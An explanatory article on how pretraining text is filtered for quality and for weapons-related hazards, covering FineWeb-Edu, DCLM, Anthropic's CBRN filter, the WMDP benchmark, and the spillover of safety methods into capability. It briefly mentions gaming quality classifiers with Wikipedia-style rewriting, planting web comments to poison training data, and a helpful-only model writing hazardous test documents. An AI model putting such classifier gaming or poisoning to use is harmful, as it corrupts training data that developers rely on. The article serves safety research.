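# Filtering hazardous text from training data, and what it teaches about selecting data for capability

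## How training text is filtered, and why the two uses are compared

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The text comes mainly from the public web, and developers discard much more of it than they keep. In the same process, they use a quality filter to keep the documents that make a model more capable than others do, and a hazard filter to remove documents that would teach it dangerous skills, such as weapons biology or hacking.

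### From web crawl to training mix

Most public corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive of web snapshots collected since 2007. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the later steps in unusual detail.

Extraction software removes the menus, cookie notices and footers that surround the main text of a crawled HTML page. The choice of software affects the quality of the trained model. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained identical models on two extractions of the same crawl, and the cleaner extraction produced a clearly better model.

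Simple rules come next. The Olmo team blocked web addresses known for spam and adult content, dropped documents that were too short, too long, repetitive or full of symbols, and kept only English. Then it removed duplicates: first exact copies, then near-copies such as one article under two different page headers, and finally long passages that recur across the corpus. The web part of the corpus shrank like this:

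| After this step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Rules | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Sampling into the final mix | 3.15 billion |

Scoring comes between the last two rows. A classifier is a program, usually a small model trained on labelled examples, that scores each document on how well it fits a class. The Olmo team used one classifier to sort documents into 24 topics and another to score their quality. A filter then removes documents that score above or below a set threshold. The Olmo team divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score so it could drop poor tiers and repeat good ones.

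The last decision before training is the data mixture, the proportions in which sources and topics appear. Pretraining took more than 90% of the computing budget, so the team could not test mixtures at full size. Instead, it trained many small proxy models of 30 million parameters (adjustable numbers), each on a different mixture, and fitted formulas to predict performance from the proportions. The final mixture contained 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages.

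Other developers follow much the same sequence. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes extraction, rules, deduplication and model-based filtering for a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens. But the details can change the result a great deal. For *CuraWeb*, a corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the conventional rules would have kept 12.7 billion of their 39.1 billion documents, while looser rules kept 34.2 billion. One conventional rule, which removed pages with a low share of alphabetic characters in order to catch garbled text, had also been deleting mathematics.

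Suppose a web page contains a university lecture on how influenza viruses come to spread through the air between mammals. Extraction leaves 1,400 words of English prose, which pass the rules. Three mirror sites carry the same lecture, and deduplication keeps one copy. The topic classifier labels it as science. The quality classifier scores it 0.93 out of 1, which puts it in the top tier, so it may be repeated several times during training. A hazard filter in the same pipeline scores it 0.7 for weapons-relevant biology. The filter deletes the lecture if the threshold is 0.5, but keeps it and allows the repeats if the threshold is 0.8.

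### Measuring a filter and its effect

A filter can remove text that it should have kept, or keep text that it should have removed. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 documents are hazardous and that a filter flags 30 documents, 15 of them hazardous. Its precision, the share of flagged items that belong to the target class, is 15/30, or 50%. Its recall, the share of the target class that it flags, is 15/20, or 75%. A lower threshold for removal raises recall and usually costs precision. The F1 score combines the two:

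$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

In this example, F1 is 0.6. A filter that flagged all 1,000 documents would have perfect recall but 2% precision, so its F1 would be 0.04.

A filter's precision can be very low. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) asked eleven evaluators to read samples of the text that their filter for harmful content had flagged for removal. The evaluators judged only 9.43% of it harmful. Another 5.86% discussed hateful views neutrally or argued against them, and nearly all the rest was harmless. However, only 0.66% of the documents the filter would have kept were harmful, and the final threshold removed just 3.7% of the corpus. A developer with web text to spare can accept that loss. It would matter much more in a field such as virology,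 where good text is scarce and much of it resembles the text the filter is meant to remove.

Precision and recall describe the classifier. To find out what a filter does to a model, developers have to train one, and the basic measure is then the loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the tokens that actually come next. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

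where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to token $x_t$ after reading the tokens before it. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, $e^{L}$. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens each time.

An ablation is a comparison of training runs that differ in one ingredient, here the training data. For each version of their corpus, Penedo and colleagues trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters and averaged their scores to reduce random variation, keeping the model design and number of tokens the same across versions. They trained more than 70 models this way, using roughly 80,000 hours of processing time on Nvidia's H100 chips. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues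 (2025) used the same kind of comparison to test a hazard filter. In each pair of models, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on filtered text, which the team drew from a larger pool so that both had the same number of examples. Researchers testing a quality filter want scores to rise, while those testing a hazard filter want the hazard score to fall and the others to stay the same.

That pattern involves two sets of knowledge. A filter should keep the forget set out of a model and leave the retain set intact. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medicine as the forget set and included the closely related field of biology in the retain set. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they could not train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities. Success meant a high loss on medical articles and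 a near-normal loss on biology articles.

### WMDP, the usual test of dangerous knowledge

Most researchers test models for knowledge of weapons and hacking with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. The current version is smaller, with 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from trained models. A public test cannot print the dangerous facts themselves, so the questions cover knowledge that leads to those facts, is closely related to them or forms part of them. To check that a model has kept its other knowledge, researchers often use MMLU, a general exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects.

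A low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need. A high score is less conclusive, because the model may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the same caution about its own chemistry results. There is some evidence, though from only two models, that WMDP scores track knowledge that is actually hazardous. The WMDP team held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and both models scored about as well on them as on the public ones, before and after the team suppressed the models' hazardous knowledge.

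Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%, and only the margin above that suggests knowledge. Chen and colleagues reported that filtering cut accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the score fell by 2.9 points out of a margin of 8.7. Their unfiltered model already knew little about the subject. A model without the knowledge can also score somewhat above 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found 405 biology questions, 31.8% of the total, that a model could answer without seeing the question. Small changes near the bottom of the scale should therefore be treated with some caution.

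### Where the two kinds of filter came from

Quality filtering began as a search for web text that resembles good reference text. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) scored each web page by its perplexity under a simple language model trained on Wikipedia. Low perplexity meant that the page read like Wikipedia. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, reports filtering Common Crawl by similarity to high-quality corpora, which reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or 1.3% of the original. Later work defined quality more specifically, and classifiers for educational value are among the best-known examples.

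Hazard filtering began with toxic language. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes how the builders of C4, an early web corpus, discarded every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. Ngo and colleagues pointed out that such lists miss hateful pages written in polite words and delete scholarly pages about hate. They still used a word list, but followed it with a second filter, in which a language model scored an excerpt from the beginning of each document. The targets changed in August 2025, when O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text on biology relevant to weapons, and Chen and colleagues filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A year later, researchers had also applied the method to models of protein sequences, although *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found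 that a fairly small amount of further training could undo it.

### Can work that removes abilities speed up capabilities?

Filtering weapons knowledge out of a model makes it less able in one area, so this appears to be safety work that nobody could use to build stronger AI. One measurement seems to support that view. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave 26 chat models a general capability score based on twelve standard benchmarks and checked how closely various safety scores followed it. Many safety scores rose with capability, so a laboratory could raise them just by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as safety progress. Safety scores on WMDP, where low accuracy counts as safe, fell as capability rose, with correlations of −87.5% for biology, −86.0% for cybersecurity and −81.1% for chemistry. Bigger models do worse on this measure, and the only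 way to improve the score is to suppress the knowledge.

This result concerns the test, however, not what researchers learn while building a filter that does well on it. To remove one kind of knowledge and keep related knowledge, they have to learn how to label documents cheaply, where to set thresholds, how well a small training run predicts the results of a large one, and which text produces which ability. A team trying to make a model better at chemistry would want to know most of this too.

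Differential progress is progress that advances safety more than it advances the capabilities that create the risk. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that safety researchers demonstrate it by reporting how their methods affect general capabilities as well as safety. They called unintended gains in general capability "capabilities externalities", and they did not hold that such gains are always bad, since a more capable model may also avoid more mistakes. Capability spillover is what safety research teaches developers about making models more capable. It can occur even when the filtered model shows no capabilities externality. A hazard filter may leave its own model no stronger in any subject, while the technique behind it improves another company's model.

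How much this matters depends partly on what laboratories already know, which outsiders cannot easily tell. Penedo and colleagues note that companies often treat data curation as a closely guarded trade secret. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports similar gaps on the safety side, where the documents that developers publish with their models often omit how much text a filter removed and how much computing it used. A newcomer may learn a good deal from a published hazard study that may offer nothing new to a company with years of private data experiments.

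Filtering for safety and filtering for capability use some of the same methods. Chen and colleagues tried a scorer like the one in *CCNet*, but its language model specialised in harmful text instead of Wikipedia, and low perplexity counted against a document. The CuraWeb pipeline uses a single model of 300 million parameters to score every document for educational value and safety in the same pass, and a low safety score is one of the grounds for removal.

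The other kind of overlap is in the text removed, which does not follow from shared methods. A page of slurs and spam would probably fail both kinds of filter, whereas the influenza lecture would fail the hazard filter but be favoured by a quality filter. Overlap in method matters for spillover, because a technique can move from one target to another. Overlap in text affects how much capability a developer loses by filtering for hazards. The developer loses almost nothing when a hazard filter deletes text that a quality filter would have deleted anyway, but deleting text that a quality filter would have kept sacrifices some capability, which gives the developer a reason to leave the hazard filter out.

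## Classifiers that select text for capability

A classifier that sorts good web pages from poor ones needs examples of both, and people cannot label enough pages by hand. Two open datasets from 2024 obtained these examples in different ways, and many later pipelines have borrowed from one or the other. FineWeb-Edu used a large language model to grade a sample of pages. DCLM started with text that was likely to be good and trained a classifier to tell it from the rest of the web.

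### FineWeb-Edu: a large model grades and a small one copies

FineWeb-Edu is the educational part of FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues drew 460,000 random pages from one Common Crawl snapshot and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, grade each for educational value by adding up points from 0 to 5. A page earned one point if it had some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements. It had to be coherent and introduce ideas from a school curriculum to reach three, and only a page perfectly suited to teaching children got five. The team set the level at primary and middle school so that the model would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

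Running a model of that size over the whole corpus would have cost far too much, so the team trained a cheap copy. They took an existing embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content, and left it unchanged. On top of it they fitted a linear regression:

$$\hat g(x)=w^{\top}e(x)+b$$

Here $e(x)$ is the embedding of page $x$, $\hat g(x)$ is the predicted grade, and training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The team fitted them on 410,000 of Llama's grades and held back the other 50,000 for testing. They rounded each prediction to a whole number and dropped every page below 3, so a page with a raw score of 2.6 stayed in. On the held-back pages, this threshold gave an F1 score of 82%. The score is calculated against Llama's grades, so it measures how closely the classifier matches them, not whether Llama graded well.

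Scoring the corpus took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, and the filter kept 1.3 trillion tokens, less than 9% of the total. The team then trained its usual test models on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Filtering raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. These are 2024 results from very small models, so the differences matter more than the scores themselves. The filtered corpus also greatly reduced the training needed to reach a given score. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next-best open corpus on that test, needed 300 billion.

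The selection also narrowed what the model knew. Perplexity fell from 32.3 to 23.4 on arXiv research papers and from 12.7 to 10.2 on Wikipedia's biology pages. It rose from 14.5 to 18.3 on ordinary Common Crawl text and from 247 to 575 on a set of tweets in African American English. The classifier had kept a lot of history and teaching material and cut back on business, entertainment and travel.

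### DCLM: good examples against ordinary web text

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is a contest in selecting training data. Every entrant selects from the same pool of 240 trillion tokens and uses the same training recipe, and the resulting models are evaluated on the same 53 tests. The organisers' own entry, DCLM-Baseline, relies on fastText, a fast classifier that considers only the words and two-word sequences in a text.

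The team trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were good examples, drawn from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training AI assistants, and from highly rated posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other half was a random sample of web text that had already passed the usual rules. Each document was labeled by its source, so nobody had to grade individual pages. The team then used the classifier to score the web text and kept the top 10%.

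This simple method beat more elaborate ones. The scores below come from models with 1.4 billion parameters. Each is an average over 22 tests, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

| How the text was selected | Score |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 27.5 |
| Pages that other pages link to | 26.1 |
| Removal of pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier on embeddings | 27.2 |
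| Asking a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 |
| High confidence of a language model in the words | 29.2 |
| fastText | 30.2 |

The choice of good examples seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of method. With models of 6.9 billion parameters, using the instruction-and-Reddit mix as the good examples gave a score of 41.0, compared with 37.5 for a mix resembling the one behind GPT-3's filter and 35.7 for Wikipedia. Keeping more of the documents lowered the score, to 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for choosing training text.

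DCLM's largest model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 64% on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train. In a direct comparison on about 280 billion tokens, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8% on MMLU, and one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. Because DCLM's classifier was trained on questions and answers, it could have selected pages containing the test. The team removed the overlaps they could find and retrained, and the MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. Leaked questions therefore probably do not explain the gain, but it could still come from the selected text generally resembling the format of the tests.

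### Grading by comparison

A language model asked to grade pages one at a time can be erratic. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, asked GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of texts instead. In a small trial on ten documents that they had ranked by writing style, the comparisons agreed with their ranking better than single grades did (a rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement). They then collected judgments on 250,000 pairs for each of four traits: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. To turn these into a score for each text, they assumed that the chance of the judge preferring text B to text A depends only on the gap between their scores:

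$$p_{B\succ A}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_B-s_A)}}$$

When text B scores one point higher than text A, the judge picks B about 73% of the time. A 1.3-billion-parameter model learned to predict the scores and rated 260 billion tokens in the equivalent of 520 H100 hours, using roughly five times as much compute per token as the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

Wettig and colleagues sampled documents with probability proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is the document's rating, instead of keeping only those above a cutoff. At $\tau=2$, a document rated two points above another is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the method keeps only the top-rated text, and models trained that way did very well on some tasks and poorly on others. With the softer sampling, selecting for educational value improved results by 1.8% on average across ten tasks, about as much as training 50% longer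 on randomly chosen text. Selecting for writing style gave the lowest perplexity but hardly helped on the tasks. It is hard to tell which trait will help without training a model on the selected text.

### Pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Newer pipelines keep the 2024 designs and change the parts around them. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) filtered data for a German model meant to run on phones. They used a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to grade 1.4 million documents from 0 to 5, then fitted a regression to the grades, much as the FineWeb team had. To compare cutoff scores, they trained a model on 20 billion tokens for each. A cutoff of 1 brought no improvement over rule-based filtering alone. A cutoff of 2 did improve on it, and 3 brought no further gain, so they chose 2.

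They also used a small language model to rewrite documents that just missed the cut, scoring between 1.5 and 2, as textbook passages or blog posts. These documents came to 84 billion tokens. A model trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as one trained on documents that had passed the cut. A classifier can therefore identify text worth rewriting as well as text worth keeping. Like *Olmo 3*, *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes showing the model high-value text more often.

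Other pipelines run the classifier at a different stage or use several classifiers. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish pipeline in which the quality classifier runs in the same pass as the rules. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, reports that running the classifier first and letting high-scoring pages skip the rules kept only 0.4% more documents. For medical text, *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes a topic classifier that cuts each source to under a tenth of its size, followed by separate small annotators for traits such as educational quality and the density of medical terms. Training these annotators to imitate large models cut the cost of labelling the corpus about tenfold.

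Classifiers trained in one language also work in others, which helps where good examples are scarce. Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, trained a classifier on the English examples used for DCLM, with embeddings that place sentences with similar meanings close together regardless of language. Although the classifier was trained on no labelled French, German or Chinese, using it to filter text in those languages improved the resulting models by 2–4%.

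Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, found that training a classifier on many languages usually worked better than training it on one. In Spanish, average accuracy was 36.4% without a filter, 37.5% with a Spanish classifier and 38.6% with a multilingual one. A classifier trained only on Nordic languages also chose better French text than one trained on French. The researchers cannot say whether it learned something general about good writing or just the formatting that their good examples share across languages. They also replaced the random web pages used as negative examples with harder ones, which were fluent but not very useful pages that an earlier classifier had placed between the 50th and 75th percentiles. This improved the results in French and Spanish.

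### Why the filters work

The usual explanation is that developers would like to train on the good examples themselves, have too few of them, and use the classifier to find more text of the same kind. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, argue that this is mostly wrong, and their argument starts from what such a classifier computes. If it has learned its task perfectly from equal numbers of good examples and web pages, its score for page $x$ is

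$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two $p$ terms are the probabilities of such a page in the good set and on the web. The ranking depends only on the ratio between them. Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the good set and 2% of the web. It scores 0.5. Another kind makes up 0.4% of the good set but only 0.02% of the web, and it scores 0.95. The classifier prefers the second kind even though the first is five times as common among the good examples, because it rewards distance from ordinary web text as well as closeness to the good set.

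Their experiments fit this account. They trained 350-million-parameter models on filtered web text, varying the good set and how tightly they filtered. Tighter filtering generally raised accuracy on the easier ARC questions. If the filter were finding more text like the good set, tighter filtering should also have made the models better at predicting that set. With most of the sets, prediction improved only up to a point and then got worse. With two of these, the tightest filters produced models that predicted the good set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. They then split one good set into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter tightened, loss kept falling on the top-scoring part but rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. In effect, the classifier had also filtered the good set, rejecting the examples that looked most like ordinary web pages.

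It follows that filtered web text might beat the good set as training material, and Nait Saada and colleagues tested this too. They needed a good set large enough to train on, so they kept the top 20% of a web corpus. They then used that set as the reference for a second round of filtering and kept the top 1%. The model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for the model trained on the reference set. This result is a little less striking because the reference set was itself loosely filtered web text, and tighter cuts had generally done better anyway. But the DCLM experiments provide independent support. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of their filtered web text with Wikipedia, books, code and other respected sources, the average score fell by 1.2 points, although the same addition helped every less well-filtered corpus they tried.

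If filters work mainly by removing bad text, their value should shrink as models become better able to ignore it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found this pattern in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* when they compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it, including one put through the whole DCLM pipeline. Small models did better on filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample once they had trained long enough, and large models even gained from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order. The filtered versions were at a disadvantage because they were smaller. The DCLM version kept 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so a long training run had to repeat it many times. However, the experiment imitates the situation of a developer with nearly unlimited computing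 power, who would face the same shortage at full scale.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the full 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text would overtake training on text filtered by a standard set of rules at around $10^{30}$ operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs, so quality filters should remain worth using for some years, mostly to save computing.

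### Encyclopedia style

A classifier meant to find educational text can also learn from its labels to reward style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation and keep the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two Nvidia classifiers rose more. Depending on the classifier, rewriting lifted 5–7% of the pages past a cutoff score of 3. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined. Anyone could exploit this to get text into training corpora by writing in the style the classifiers favor.

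Some of the error may come from the large model that supplied the grades. Three human raters applied the FineWeb-Edu prompt to 100 documents and graded them 0.77 points lower on average than Llama did. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap could well be smaller on ordinary pages. Not every rise in score is a mistake, either. A rewritten page may be clearer, and the German experiment suggests that rewriting can make mediocre text more useful for training. The test does show that the score changes with presentation when the information is supposed to stay the same.

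### The recipe in general form

Apart from their subject, the model-graded filters follow one procedure:

1. Define a trait in terms that a reader could check on a single page.
2. Have a large model grade a sample of pages for it, or compare them in pairs. DCLM's shortcut is to collect text that already has the trait.
3. Train a small, cheap model to reproduce the labels, and test it on pages held back from training.
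4. Score the whole corpus with the small model.
5. Train models on text selected at several cuts, and choose the cut that gives the best results.

This procedure is specific to capability only in the trait it scores and the tests used to choose the cutoff. In *Tucano 2 Cool*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) had one large model label 700,000 Portuguese documents for both educational quality and toxicity, then trained small classifiers to reproduce each set of labels. They wanted more educational text and less toxic text. A team filtering out weapons-relevant biology would need a new prompt, new tests and a cutoff that removes high-scoring documents, but it could reuse much of the remaining software.

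## Classifiers that detect hazardous text

Few developers explain how they chose a hazard filter. OpenAI has written that it reused its existing filters to remove hazardous biosecurity text from an open-weights model's training data. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, attributed such secrecy to both competition and copyright risks. Some developers are at an early stage. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal data, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work.

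The Anthropic study is an exception. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, picked one, and trained models to see whether it worked. They also reported an unfavorable result.

### The methods and where they came from

The team counted six methods. They fall into five families, two of which came in two versions.

| Family | How it scores a document | Cost |
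|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A model trained further on labelled harmful and harmless text gives a score | Low: a model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Prompted constitutional classifier | A large model reads a set of written rules and flags text that breaks them | High: Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss | Two language models predict the text, and the score is the gap between them | High: Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
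| fastText | A simple classifier weighs single words and two-word sequences | Orders of magnitude below the small model |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely the text mentions names on a list | Lowest |

Only the constitutional classifiers began as safety tools. Their constitution is a written set of rules about what content is acceptable. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company first built these classifiers to monitor a deployed model's inputs and outputs and block harmful material. Chen and colleagues used them on training documents instead. Apart from the rules, their method looks a lot like the label-and-distil recipe behind FineWeb-Edu.

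The name list descends from the word lists that early web corpora used to filter out obscenity, but it scores a document by the density of listed names, so one mention of a nerve agent in a long history of the First World War counts for little. Developers often use fastText, a general-purpose tool, more than once in the same pipeline. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), a study of whether planted web comments survive into training data, first uses it to keep pages with a probability above 0.65 of being English. It then uses a second fastText classifier to score quality, with a different cutoff for each topic. A team can turn fastText into a hazard filter by changing only the labels.

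### Holdout loss

The holdout-loss score is the oldest of the five, and until 2025 the best-known work on it was about training better models or training them faster.

An early version comes from machine translation. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, wanted a language model suited to speeches in the European Parliament. They had 48 million tokens of proceedings and 3.4 billion tokens of news. They trained one small model on the proceedings and another on a random sample of the news, then scored every news sentence $s$ by

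$$H_I(s)-H_N(s)$$

where $H$ is the loss per word, $I$ marks the model of the proceedings and $N$ the model of the news. They kept the sentences with the lowest scores, which the first model predicted unusually well compared with the second. A model trained on the best selection, less than 7% of the news, had a perplexity of 101 on unseen proceedings. A model trained on all the news had 135. Selecting by the first model's loss alone, without the subtraction, got only to 124 and needed 36% of the news.

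The subtraction helps because some text is easy for any model to predict. Suppose a cake recipe has a perplexity of 6 under both a general model and a model specialised in weapons text, while a page on nerve agents has a perplexity of 12 under the general model and 6 under the specialised one. The specialised model's perplexity is the same for both pages, so it can't be used alone to distinguish them. Subtracting the specialised model's loss from the general model's gives $\ln 6-\ln 6=0$ for the recipe and $\ln 12-\ln 6\approx 0.69$ for the nerve agent page.

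Chen and colleagues credit the method to Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, who used it to speed up ordinary training, mostly of image classifiers. In their version the score of an example $x$ at training step $t$ is

$$\text{score}_t(x)=L(x;\theta_t)-L(x;\theta_{\text{holdout}})$$

The first term is the current loss of the model in training. The second is the loss of a separate, usually smaller model that has already trained on a held-out sample of the same kind of data. At each step the researchers drew a large batch, scored it, and trained only on the examples with the highest scores. This favours examples that the model can learn but hasn't yet, because those it has already learnt have a low first term, and mislabelled ones have a high second term, since the holdout model could not predict them either. On a million clothing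 photographs scraped from the web, the method reached its target accuracy in 18 times fewer steps than training in random order. A poor holdout model could still be useful, and the researchers used one with 62% accuracy for 40 training runs across five model designs.

The hazard filter uses

$$\text{score}(x)=L(x;\theta_{\text{base}})-L(x;\theta_{\text{canary}})$$

and the shape is the same, but three things have changed. The second model, which Chen and colleagues call a canary, specialises in harmful text instead of learning from an ordinary sample. They made it either by training the base model further on harmful documents or, in the other version, by putting such documents in the prompt of a model that does not refuse requests. The first term now comes from a finished model, so each document has one fixed score. In the 2022 method the recipe's score would shift: early on the model's loss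 might be 4.0 against the holdout model's 1.8, a gap of 2.2, and later 1.9 against 1.8, at which point training would skip it. Finally, a high score now gets a document deleted, where before it got the document used.

The fine-tuned version closely resembles a method for selecting data for capability. In *CoLoR-Filter*, Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a base model further on a small sample of the text they wanted to do well on, computed this same difference for each candidate, and kept the candidates with the largest. They used two models of 150 million parameters to choose data for a model of 1.2 billion. The larger model matched one trained on 25 billion randomly chosen tokens while using 25 times less data when the target was books, and 11 times less when the target was eight multiple-choice tests. If the target sample were weapons text and the highest-ranked candidates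 were discarded, this would be Anthropic's filter.

That makes holdout loss the clearest case of a shared method. The papers also share authors. Mrinank Sharma co-wrote the 2022 paper and the Anthropic study, and Andreas Kirsch co-wrote the 2022 paper and *CoLoR-Filter*. Anyone who worked out how small a canary can be and still detect weapons text would also learn something about choosing textbooks. The obvious thing to improve is the amount of compute the method needs. *No Train No Gain* (2023), which tests methods for making language-model training more efficient, lists three sources of extra compute in the 2022 method: training the holdout model, running it over the whole training set, and scoring candidates during training. Using a fixed score removes the third, but both models still have to process the whole corpus. That is infeasible for trillions of tokens if both models are the size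 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### A test set written by a model

Chen and colleagues had no documents with known labels for choosing among their classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. For the harmless documents, Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For the harmful ones, a version of Sonnet trained to help with any request answered questions from WMDP.

On this set, the prompted classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 and the small fine-tuned one had 0.94. The prompted classifier used Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the entire corpus, so the small model scanned it instead. The team then tried to improve on the small model by flagging documents with the list of names in parallel and, separately, by adding the prompted classifier as a second step. Since the prompted classifier had the higher score, the two-step filter should have been the best of the three.

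It was the worst of the filters. For each filter, the team trained models at several thresholds and compared how much weapons knowledge and ordinary science the models kept. The list of names made no consistent difference, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of what the list would have caught. Models trained on text from the two-step filter did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text.

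Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Real web documents differ from the synthetic ones, and harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn to recognize it from examples. A simpler cause may also have contributed. If the second step reviewed only the documents the first had flagged, as the resources it used suggest, it could only let documents back in. That would weaken the filter but would not by itself raise the score above an unfiltered model's. The small excess over the unfiltered model could be noise.

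The ranking of classifiers on the test did not carry over to the ranking of filters. This failure is more striking because WMDP questions were used both to generate the harmful test documents and to measure what the trained models knew, which should have favoured the classifier that won the test. The synthetic documents, harmful and harmless, were all tidy answers to exam questions, written by a single author, so the test did not include messier text such as forum threads or badly extracted PDFs.

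Researchers choosing data for capability had met the same problem. In work on pairs of images and captions, *Data Filtering Networks* reports that a model with high accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, can choose worse training data than a model with low ImageNet accuracy trained on a small amount of good data. Quality filters can also favour exam-like text. *Gaperon* (2025), on a family of English and French models, reports that the DCLM classifier ranks every sample from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in its top 5%. If some of those questions have leaked into the crawl, keeping only the top 5% of documents makes them about 20 times as common in training. The classifier built for Gaperon, whose labels came from a broader prompt about accuracy, clarity and depth, did not favour these samples as strongly.

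A classifier for conversations shows a milder form of the gap. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built it to detect people seeking help with nuclear weapons. In tests on hundreds of synthetic prompts, it caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and raised no false alarms. On real traffic it still caught deliberate tests by Anthropic's staff, but it also flagged people talking about events in the Middle East. Summarising several flagged conversations together made it clear that these people were discussing the news, so a second stage can help when it has more context than the first.

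### What the chosen filter did

The team chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. At a threshold of 0.939, filtering with it reduced weapons knowledge by 33%, measured as accuracy above guessing. Raw accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a relative drop of only 8.6%. Each accuracy has an uncertainty of 0.4 points. If those are independent standard errors, the 33% has a standard error of between 5 and 6 points, so the effect is probably real, but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 44%.

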